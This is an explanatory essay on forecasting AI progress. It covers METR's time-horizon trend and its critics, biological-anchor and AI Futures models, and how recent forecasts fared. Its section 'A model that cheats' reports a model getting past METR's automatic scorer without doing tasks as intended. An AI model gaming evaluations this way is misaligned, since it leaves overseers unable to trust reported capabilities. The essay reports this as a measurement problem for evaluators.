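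That condition is very uncertain, since a program had to be able to score even the messiest of these tasks. A commenter on Scholl's post considers the result relevant but inconclusive because METR doesn't have any very messy tasks. Kwa writes that AI companies can train on tasks of this kind, so METR could avoid overestimating AI only by building more realistic tasks than the companies do.

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. Horizons again grew exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The benchmark's task lengths are programmers' estimates rather than measured times. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the estimates are too low for the easiest problems, which would make weak models look worse and growth look faster. They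 may be right, but a forecaster needs to know how fast horizons grow as well as that the growth is exponential. The 3.8 doublings needed to reach a horizon of one working month would take about nine months at the faster rate and about 18 at the slower one.

METR's most realistic check used a small number of jobs from its own software projects. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these jobs as the staff who maintained the code. The AI models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted and worse than the staff's times predicted. A model's horizon therefore depends heavily on whose time METR measures. The difference between the two groups equals 2.3 to 4.2 doublings of the horizon, or 7 to 12 months at one doubling every 89 days.

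Horizons differ even more between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but in visual computer use they were 40 to 100 times shorter, and a factor of 100 is more than six doublings. The gap was partly due to the models' trouble seeing what was on the screen.

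Together, the checks support the claim that horizons grow exponentially on tasks a program can score. They give much less support to any particular growth rate, and almost none to the idea that a model has the same horizon on every kind of task.

### Difficulty and duration

Scholl's more basic objection is that the time a task takes doesn't measure how hard it is. Claude Shannon needed about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen needed about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but Scholl sees no sense in which Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard as Shannon's. Tasks can also be difficult in unrelated ways. Digging a canal across Mexico with a shovel is physically hard, persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine is socially hard, and discovering the laws of electromagnetism is scientifically hard. Scholl doubts that hours can measure all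 of these on a common scale, and he can't think of a way to describe Isaac Newton's unusual productivity as a long time horizon.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a similar point with Rein. People who know how to multiply 67 by 34 by hand can do it in a couple of minutes. Solving a simple differential equation may take no longer, but far fewer people know how. Rein answered that METR partly wants to leave such expertise out. Other benchmarks contain questions that very few people can answer, and AI models do well on them while still failing at long jobs that many people find easy. He suggested that removing expertise might bring task length closer to the number of actions a task requires, and so to something like agency. He called this speculative. METR hasn't removed expertise completely. One of its long tasks is to break a modified version of MD5, an old method of scrambling data,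 and Rein admits that this depends more on knowledge than on a long series of actions.

Scholl is right that duration isn't difficulty, but the trend only requires longer tasks to be harder for AI on average, at least among the tasks in the test. METR can check this. In the original data, the logarithm of human time accounted for 83% of the variation in how often models succeeded at a task. This relationship is strong partly because the tasks range from seconds to hours. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from late 2025, removed the shortest tasks and found that the figure fell to about 50%. One of METR's authors replied that any correlation weakens over a narrower range, and that METR added the short tasks to see whether the relationship would hold over a wider one.

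Both points are fair. Human time reliably predicts that a ten-hour task will be harder for a model than a ten-second one, but it is less reliable for comparing a two-hour task with an eight-hour one. Nobody has tested whether it predicts difficulty at all for projects like Shannon's. The objection therefore does little to undermine the measured trend, but it becomes more serious as the target gets longer, and it applies most to the last row of the table above.

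### A flat stretch in the curve

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examine the relationship between time and difficulty more closely. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, replaced this assumption with a flexible curve *f* that converts human time into difficulty for AI:

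log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here *p* is the chance of success and α is the model's ability. METR's version is the special case in which *f* is a straight line. Using results from 26 models on 228 tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that *f* was close to a straight line over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

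The new curve predicted success on held-out groups of tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 measures tested. The improvement came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these, the new estimate fell outside METR's 95% interval.

This doesn't overturn the exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian explicitly don't challenge. They emphasise that the method estimates horizons without using release dates, so nothing forces the horizons to rise steadily over time. They also found that METR's published horizons almost exactly match their own estimates of the models' abilities once both are on the same scale. METR may therefore have tracked ability well but expressed it in a slightly wrong unit. As with Epoch AI's index, that wouldn't undermine a forecast of when the horizon will reach a certain value, though a model with that value might not complete half the tasks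 of that length.

The finding is a bigger problem beyond the range of the existing tasks, where the relationship may not stay straight. If tasks between 100 and 1,000 hours are about equally hard for AI, models will pass through that range very quickly. If difficulty rises steeply instead, they may take much longer than the trend implies. The data up to 30 hours could be identical in both cases, even though models would reach tasks that take a working month at very different dates.

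*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines errors in the human task times, which METR treats as exact. If those times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones and could change the doubling time.

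*How to game the METR plot* suggests that the exponential trend is partly a product of the formula. Its author estimated horizons from each model's overall success rate, ignoring which tasks it had solved, and still got a similar trend. A METR employee replied that other curves also produce exponential growth. The employee thinks the trend comes from the data, because the tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of the time humans take to complete them and the models' overall scores rise by a roughly constant amount each year.

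This explanation shows that the time horizon depends heavily on the human completion times. Another commenter noted that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 75% of the tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and o3 about 66%, yet the horizon of Opus 4.5 was about twice that of GPT-5 and three times that of o3. Someone who saw only the percentages might conclude that a year of heavy investment had raised the score by less than ten points. The growth is exponential in hours, not in the share of tasks solved, although METR's conversion into hours isn't arbitrary, because people do take that long to complete the tasks.

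### Too few long tasks

According to *How to game the METR plot*, the leading models had horizons of between one and four hours for most of 2025, a range in which METR's original set had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but METR gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes because it solved none of the tasks that take two to four hours. There were only about six of these longer tasks, and most came from cybersecurity contests. The author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on such skills for safety reasons. If so, Anthropic's policy on cybersecurity noticeably shortened the model's estimated horizon for software in general.

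METR has since added tasks, but models have improved faster than the supply of long tasks has grown. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, they no longer put an upper limit on its estimated horizon, and the top of the interval rises sharply. Joel Becker of METR said that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours (the figure he remembered) to 8 or 20 (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

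The lengths of the longest tasks are also less certain because METR has more often had to guess them, as Cotra, who works there, points out. Kwa reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's concern that if these guesses are consistently too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. The 89-day doubling time, which gives the early dates, relies more on these long tasks than the 207-day figure does, which draws on many tasks that people completed under timed conditions.

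Better measurements would be expensive. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that having one person complete a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Having two people complete each of 50 such tasks would cost $800,000, even if nobody failed. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would give up a month of work to take part.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It adds open-ended tasks and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require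 judgement than at programming. When models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The trend therefore holds for longer tasks with checkable answers, but the results on the new kinds of task are a reason not to apply it to research as a whole.

### What a horizon doesn't mean

In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa warns against reading much into small differences between models. He has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5, and he sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. Reasonable changes in how METR timed people could also shift horizons by more than 25%. For instance, top engineers at AI companies would be faster than the people METR hired.

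The method doesn't work for every set of tasks. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which ought to reflect how many hours it takes, did not correlate with whether a model could do it. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why. The same model can have very different horizons at different activities. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

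A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that people can hand over all tasks shorter than 12 hours. Some jobs are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly or hard to notice. METR can't measure horizons at such high success rates. Kwa estimates that to measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, almost all free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so the two aren't independent measurements. Successes on very long tasks flatten that curve, so a model that gets better at them can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

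Doubling the horizon doesn't halve the work left for people, because an AI may need help half as often but with more complicated problems each time. Kwa says that working out how much a given horizon speeds up research would require recording how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking results. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are dozens of times longer than those OpenAI and Google observe in their own work.

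Kwa's last warning is about horizons of months or years, which most forecasts need. All of METR's original tasks are self-contained, whereas people usually work together on projects that last for months. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or it might be able to do the whole project without feedback. METR had no tasks in which an AI repeatedly consults a person, so its data can't show which of these a three-year horizon would mean, and the extrapolation gives a date for an ability that nobody has fully defined.

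Even so, Kwa stands by the main results, which he takes to be a doubling every six or seven months over the long run and a one-month horizon in about 2030 if that continues. He argues that errors in individual horizons hardly affect the slope because the data cover such a wide range. The slope is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. This defence works for the long-run rate but is weaker for the faster rate since 2024, which is based on fewer models and a much smaller range.

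### A model that cheats

Longer tasks alone won't solve the problem of cheating, which METR encountered when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In some runs, the model got past the automatic scorer without doing the task as intended. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating, and METR didn't consider these figures robust.

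The highest estimate is about nine times the length of the longest task in the earlier set. No model had attempted a task nearly that long in METR's tests, so the estimate comes from extending the fitted curve far beyond the data. METR trusts its measurements only up to 16 hours, and even the 71-hour estimate is well above that.

There is no neutral way to score a run in which a model cheats. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, when it may only have found a quicker way to satisfy the scorer. If a model cheats mostly on long tasks, where honest work takes the most effort, the scoring choice can change the slope of the curve as well as the horizon.

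If AI's time horizon doubles every 89 days, an 11.3-hour horizon in June 2026 would reach one month in about June 2027. A 71-hour horizon would reach one month in October 2026, and on the highest estimate AI had already passed it. All three estimates come from the same tests, and the dates differ only because of a decision about what counts as completing a task.

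## Trend forecasts and causal forecasts compared

Better scoring might settle which of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol to use, but it wouldn't show how long the trend will last. Some forecasters simply extend it. Others model the inputs that produce better AI systems, such as computing power and research labour, and ask how those inputs will change.

### Regularities that nobody could explain

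In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and he predicted that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Growth stayed near that rate for decades, and companies planned products years ahead assuming it would continue. Engineers knew why smaller components were better, but nothing in physics implied that particular rate.

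Scaling laws for language models are a similar regularity. A simple version is

L = a · C^(−α)

where *L* is a model's error at predicting text, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *a* and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. With α = 0.05, close to a value that OpenAI researchers reported in 2020, ten times as much computing power cuts the error by about 11%. Developers could therefore estimate how well an expensive model would predict text before they paid to train it, although nobody had derived α from an account of how models process language. Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws among the few forecasting inputs with "genuine predictive signal".

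These examples are a good reply to the claim that nobody can know that two things are connected without a model of the causes. But both regularities mostly helped people predict later values of the same quantity, or of quantities they could calculate from it, such as the price of computer memory. A scaling law gives a future model's error at predicting text, but not how low that error must be before a model could run a research programme.

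Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, thinks that extending trends has a good record. In a comment thread on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he cites Moore's law, the growth of the US economy and the spread of solar panels. A reader there adds that people who predict the end of a trend have done worse than people who predict its continuation, even though every trend ends. Both claims are hard to check because people more readily remember the trends that lasted.

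AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. By that rule, METR's trend since 2019 would continue until about 2033, and the faster trend since 2024 until about 2029. The rule uses no information about AI, so it can't distinguish a trend that is about to end from one that isn't.

### When the conditions change

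Economists in the 1960s had data showing that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Some concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In the 1970s, several countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas published a general explanation of such failures, now known as the Lucas critique. A regularity that economists observe under one policy partly reflects how people behave under that policy, so it may fail when the policy changes. The old relation between inflation and employment came from a period when people didn't expect much inflation. Once they did, workers asked for higher wages in advance, and rising prices stopped creating jobs. Lucas wanted economists to model the decisions that produced such regularities.

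His argument was about people who adapt to new rules, but the same problem arises with machines. For decades, each generation of computer chips had more transistors and a higher clock speed. In the mid-2000s, clock speeds levelled off at a few gigahertz, while the number of transistors kept rising. Someone with only the two charts couldn't have known which trend would level off. Engineers had a better chance of predicting it. They knew that clock speeds had risen partly because smaller transistors used less power, and that leaking current was ending those power savings.

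A causal model of progress could do the same for AI if it correctly identifies what has been driving the trend. There are at least three candidates.

The first is computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites estimates from Epoch AI that the computing power available for training the largest models grows 3.6-fold a year, while better algorithms make each unit about 3 times as effective every year. Together they raise "effective compute" by a factor of about 10.7 a year. Suppose the time horizon depends only on effective compute and doubles every four months. If the supply of chips grew only 1.4-fold a year and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, each doubling would take about six and a half months. The AI Futures Project lists chip production, investment, recruitment and energy as limits that could cause such a slowdown. The slowdown might be larger,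 because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

New training methods are another possible cause. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, attributed the faster progress since 2024 to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. Like the post *METR Time Horizons*, he expected this expansion to be limited by computing power, and he thought progress would more likely than not slow down within a year or two. His reasoning was sensible and followed the Lucas critique. But by November 2026 the evidence pointed to faster progress, at least at Anthropic.

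AI could speed up progress by contributing to AI research, but this cause is hard to identify from benchmark scores alone. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considered several explanations for an unusually high score by Anthropic on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The score might have been noise, or Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging behind, in which case the old trend would continue. Anthropic might have used an unusual amount of computing power on one model, which would bring later progress forward and leave less for the following years. The model might have learned general skills for long tasks, so progress on those tasks would keep accelerating. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that each new model helped them build the next one sooner, though Todd doubted this explanation at the time. All of these explanations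 fit the same score, but they imply very different timelines.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed rests on better evidence. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks inside the company and saw scores for unreleased models. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the change came around October 2025 and that METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate plausible. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

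The estimate that AI caused the acceleration matters more for a forecast than the acceleration itself, but outsiders can't check it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that its co-founder Sam McCandlish said this evidence could help competitors. The remaining argument largely consists of ruling out other explanations, and readers can't judge whether METR ruled out the right ones.

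Output figures don't settle the question either. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though some of his METR colleagues disagree with his note. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Even if it's right, doubling each researcher's output wouldn't double the field's speed, because experiments still have to wait for computing power.

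### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote the most influential causal forecast of AI. Its target event was "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* breaks her method into five steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain performs.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a neural network that performs as much.
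3. Lower this requirement over time as algorithms improve.
4. Estimate how much computation an AI developer could afford each year, given cheaper chips, a growing economy and a growing share of it spent on AI.
5. Find the year in which a developer can afford what the training requires.

The second step is the least certain, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The smallest was the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, and the largest was all the computation evolution needed to produce that brain. She weighted the anchors and combined them to get a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

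This is a causal model of progress but not of intelligence. It represents how money, chips and algorithms lead to larger training runs, and leaves out how a brain or a neural network thinks. It still needs to specify how much computation is enough, and it takes that number from the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected AI sooner, rejected this comparison in an essay that called biological comparisons "The Trick That Never Works". If machines think by different means, the brain's requirements may have little to do with theirs. The critics who demand a theory of intelligence have a point here, because such a theory could replace the comparison.

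Later assessments found most of the fault elsewhere. Alexander's review relies largely on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the forecast's inputs with what happened. Cotra came close on how fast companies would increase their spending and how fast computation would get cheaper, but she left out the trend towards longer training runs. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she estimated at about 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%.

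The difference matters a lot over long periods. Suppose that transformative AI requires a trillion times the effective compute of GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, and that computing power grows 3.6-fold a year. Reaching that level would take about 18 years if algorithms improve by 30% a year, and less than 12 if they improve by 200%. Spending can't keep computing power growing that fast for decades, though, and the slower it grows, the more the algorithms matter. If computing power grew only 1.4-fold a year, the same two rates of algorithmic improvement would give 46 years and 19 years.

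Cotra based her low estimate on a benchmark. Hernandez and Brown had measured how much computation six image-recognition models needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, on the ImageNet photographs. By 2019, the best of them needed 44 times less than AlexNet. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She thought the ImageNet rate was probably too fast because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow, well-defined test.

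Scholl gives a similar reason for thinking that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. The adjustment was reasonable, but it made the forecast worse. Later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on one task than on another. By 2019, researchers had already made most of the easy gains in matching AlexNet's performance at recognising photographs, but they still had plenty of room to improve on the hardest tasks. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

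One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that correcting the error might not have changed Cotra's forecast, because social pressure might have led her to offset a higher rate of algorithmic progress by adjusting something else until the date looked respectable again. Alexander replies that Hernandez and Brown's study was essentially the only suitable one available, so she had little choice. The commenter points out that when Cotra later shortened her timelines, she listed about five changes, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Nobody can prove the accusation, but the list shows that a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date. A forecaster who draws a line through METR's data also makes choices, though fewer.

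All of this concerns the forecast's inputs. The forecast itself hasn't been checked, because transformative AI hasn't arrived and 2052 is still far off. When Alexander writes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, he is comparing it with newer forecasts. The AI Futures Project makes the same comparison when it praises Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who in about 2000 predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s. Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction of human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010 can be checked, because that date has passed.

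Still, causal models have the advantage of separate inputs. Crox could identify the faulty number after five years, and other forecasters could replace it. In 2023 Tom Davidson added AI's contribution to research, which by Alexander's account moved the median from 2053 to 2043. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when it uses the faster growth seen since.

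### From a bent curve to a model of research

The AI Futures Project combines METR's trend with assumptions about what causes it. The first version, the time-horizon extension, accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025, together with a second method called "benchmarks and gaps". The extension was a forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that makes a company as productive as if all its programmers were as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and each had 30 copies.

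The forecasters first chose the time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years of human work, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. They set the current horizon at 15 minutes and the current doubling time at about 4.5 months. They gave roughly equal weight to two main curves, one in which the doubling time stays the same and another, which they called superexponential, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Finally, they shortened the resulting timeline to account for AI's help with research.

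Before that last adjustment, the time needed for *n* doublings on the superexponential curve is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite at that point, whatever its starting value. The choice of curve also determines how much the target matters:

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
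|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (250 hours) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about the target by a factor of 80. This changes the forecast by more than two years on the ordinary exponential curve, but by less than eight months on the superexponential curve.

A computational physicist who examined the code objected strongly to this curve. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds and a target of a trillion years, it would still predict a superhuman coder within 45 months. The physicist fitted another accelerating curve to METR's data, and it matched about as well. The first curve gave an infinite horizon by 2030, while the second gave a horizon of a few months. METR had only 11 data points at the time, far too few to choose between the curves.

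Another objection was to the formula that adjusted for AI's help. When run backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was over 60% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic himself thought that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The forecasters hadn't noticed because they had only run the formula forwards. Running a causal model backwards is a useful check because the results can be compared with existing data.

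Lifland read the critique before it was published and accepted several points, but he still disagreed about the general approach. He withdrew one argument for the superexponential curve, and his revised model allowed for uncertainty in how quickly doublings get shorter. The main theoretical case for some acceleration is still that steady doubling never reaches an infinite horizon. But the original write-up had already acknowledged that even a superhuman AI might not have an infinite horizon under METR's definition. METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it outperforms people, and a superhuman AI might still fail more often on longer tasks.

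Cotra has since given a more concrete reason to expect acceleration. People can't usefully divide a one-hour debugging job among several workers, but they can divide a month-long project, and they nearly always divide one that takes years. If most long projects consist of shorter ones, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some copies planning and others doing the work. She doubts this would fully work, because someone still has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it. Her argument is causal and testable, but it is about how work is structured rather than what intelligence is.

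The current model, published in December 2025, represents the causes of progress more fully. It uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, then calculates how soon a company would reach that amount from computing power, human labour and AI labour. After that, the most important quantity is "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions and learn from experiments. As in Chan and colleagues' equation, progress speeds up only if research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Under Lifland's median estimates, if only taste improved, each doubling in the speed of AI research would take 20% longer than the one before, but doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations.

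With median settings, the old model had given January 2027 for a superhuman coder on the superexponential curve, and the new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of how horizons grow | about 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
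| Computing power for experiments as a separate input | about 1 year |

Part of the two-year change came from correcting mistakes in the old model, which ignored diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug that exaggerated AI's help. The forecasters say better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did.

The forecast still depended heavily on the shape of the curve. Replacing the superexponential with a plain exponential, while keeping everything else the same, delayed Kokotajlo's estimate for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With a doubling time of four months, the plain exponential gave 2030. Lifland didn't fully trust the output and moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

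New evidence then moved the dates earlier again. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report on Anthropic. That milestone is more demanding than the superhuman coder, which his model had put in late 2031 less than a year before. The corrected model may still be the better one, but a detailed account of the causes did not keep the predicted date stable, because the date depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research, and nobody had measured that well.

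### How the forecasts have done

The available forecast scores mostly cover a short period, and the forecasters predicted very different things: some a benchmark score, some the pace of a trend, and others an event or quantity in the world.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a score, the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The longest so far was about five hours. She predicted 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher in case the faster recent trend continued. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, so one more doubling in the remaining ten months was enough to meet her forecast. By March, she thought the true figure at the end of the year would be over 100 hours, roughly what an 89-day doubling time gives.

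The forecaster may never find out how far off she was, because METR's tests had a 16-hour limit. They could show that AI had passed her 20th-percentile forecast, but not where it stood relative to her median.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares a wider set of forecasts with 18 months of progress. Several come from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel collects predictions from AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting world events. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and includes his own predictions. He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers.

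In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the quantitative measures in *AI 2027* had moved at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted for 2025. If everything continued at that rate, an event that the scenario placed in March 2027 would happen about a year later.

| Forecast | Kind | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | score | 24 hours | about 12 hours in February |
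| Todd, FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | score | 32% | 94% by September |
| Todd, LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) at the end of 2026 | score | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters, 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | score | 3 hours | reached in April |
| *AI 2027*, progress during 2025 | trend | scenario's pace | about 65% of that pace |
| Most forecasters, share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | real-world quantity | 4% | 5.7% |
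| Superforecasters, yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | real-world quantity | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Surveyed researchers, AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | real-world event | about 2054 | apparently September 2026, not yet confirmed |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies overestimated it, but their predictions for the next six months would have been quite accurate if given 6 to 18 months to come true.

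These errors aren't evidence against trend extrapolation. Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the fast and slow trends, but the fast trend continued. He also thought in percentage points, even though at low scores a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who had used a better scale and extended the recent trend would have beaten most of the panel without any theory of intelligence.

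Causal reasoning has a mixed record over the same period. The expected slowdown in reinforcement learning was a good reason to predict slower progress, but it has so far misled forecasters. On the other hand, *AI 2027* predicted that AI doing research would speed up progress, which a plain trend line gives no reason to expect. If METR's estimates are right, this kind of acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. The forecasters who expected it still disagreed about its size. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

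Most of the forecasts in the table cover the same 18 months, in which one unexpectedly fast trend affected nearly every measure, so the rows should not be counted as separate evidence. They show that forecasters underestimated AI progress in this period, but not that they always do. State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, has a longer and less one-sided record, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. Those forecasts were mostly for the following year, and the report's authors chose both the questions and the grades.

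The real-world results also differ from the benchmark results. AI reached the predicted mathematics scores years early and AI companies earned more than most people expected, but Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic output. *AI 2027* also underestimated revenue, with its largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was already earning about $65 billion. But Naam calculates that the scenario's time horizons, at an 80% success rate, are 111 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its own work and 114 times as long as Google's. A forecaster can therefore underestimate scores and revenue and still greatly overestimate what AI can do inside a research laboratory.

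No forecast of a target event such as the full automation of AI research has yet come true, and most of the predicted dates haven't passed. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts, marks his prediction of AGI by 2027 as "Open" and his prediction of an intelligence explosion in 2027–29 as "Pending". Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They also report that the median predicted date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys taken a year apart. This large change of opinion doesn't show which survey was more accurate.

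The AI Futures Project's latest forecast should be one of the first to face a real test, since all of its forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also urge companies and governments to undertake such a slowdown, and if that happens, no one will learn whether the forecast was right. This is close to Lucas's original problem, because the people whose behaviour produces the trend can read the forecast and change what they do.

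## From test tasks to the event being predicted

Even if forecasters knew that an AI system would have a one-month time horizon by the end of 2027, they still wouldn't know when AI research would be automated, because nobody has established how success on METR's tasks relates to running a research laboratory.

### Tasks that a program can mark

Scholl uses the term "benchmark bias" for the tendency of benchmarks to overstate what AI can do. He says it arises because checkable tasks tend to be easier than open ones, and because developers can train models on checkable tasks.

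Scholl also distinguishes knowing what counts as a solution from knowing what counts as progress. An engineer who wants a program to run faster knows both, because they can time each trial run. A mathematician trying to prove a conjecture can recognise a valid proof but may have no idea whether a failed attempt came close. For many open problems in physics, people know neither. Training should help most with problems like the engineer's and least with these problems in physics.

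The two causes would affect a forecast differently. If benchmark tasks are simply easier, scores may overstate ability by a fairly stable amount. If companies keep training on more kinds of tasks that can be checked, the overstatement grows, and part of the rise in scores comes from that growth rather than from greater ability.

Recent results fit the training explanation. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Developers find the method harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. This would help explain why models did worse at judgement than at programming in METR's November 2026 tests.

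The bias may also affect METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. According to Infobae's news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index it used, which covers tasks that are easy to check, could exaggerate the real improvement.

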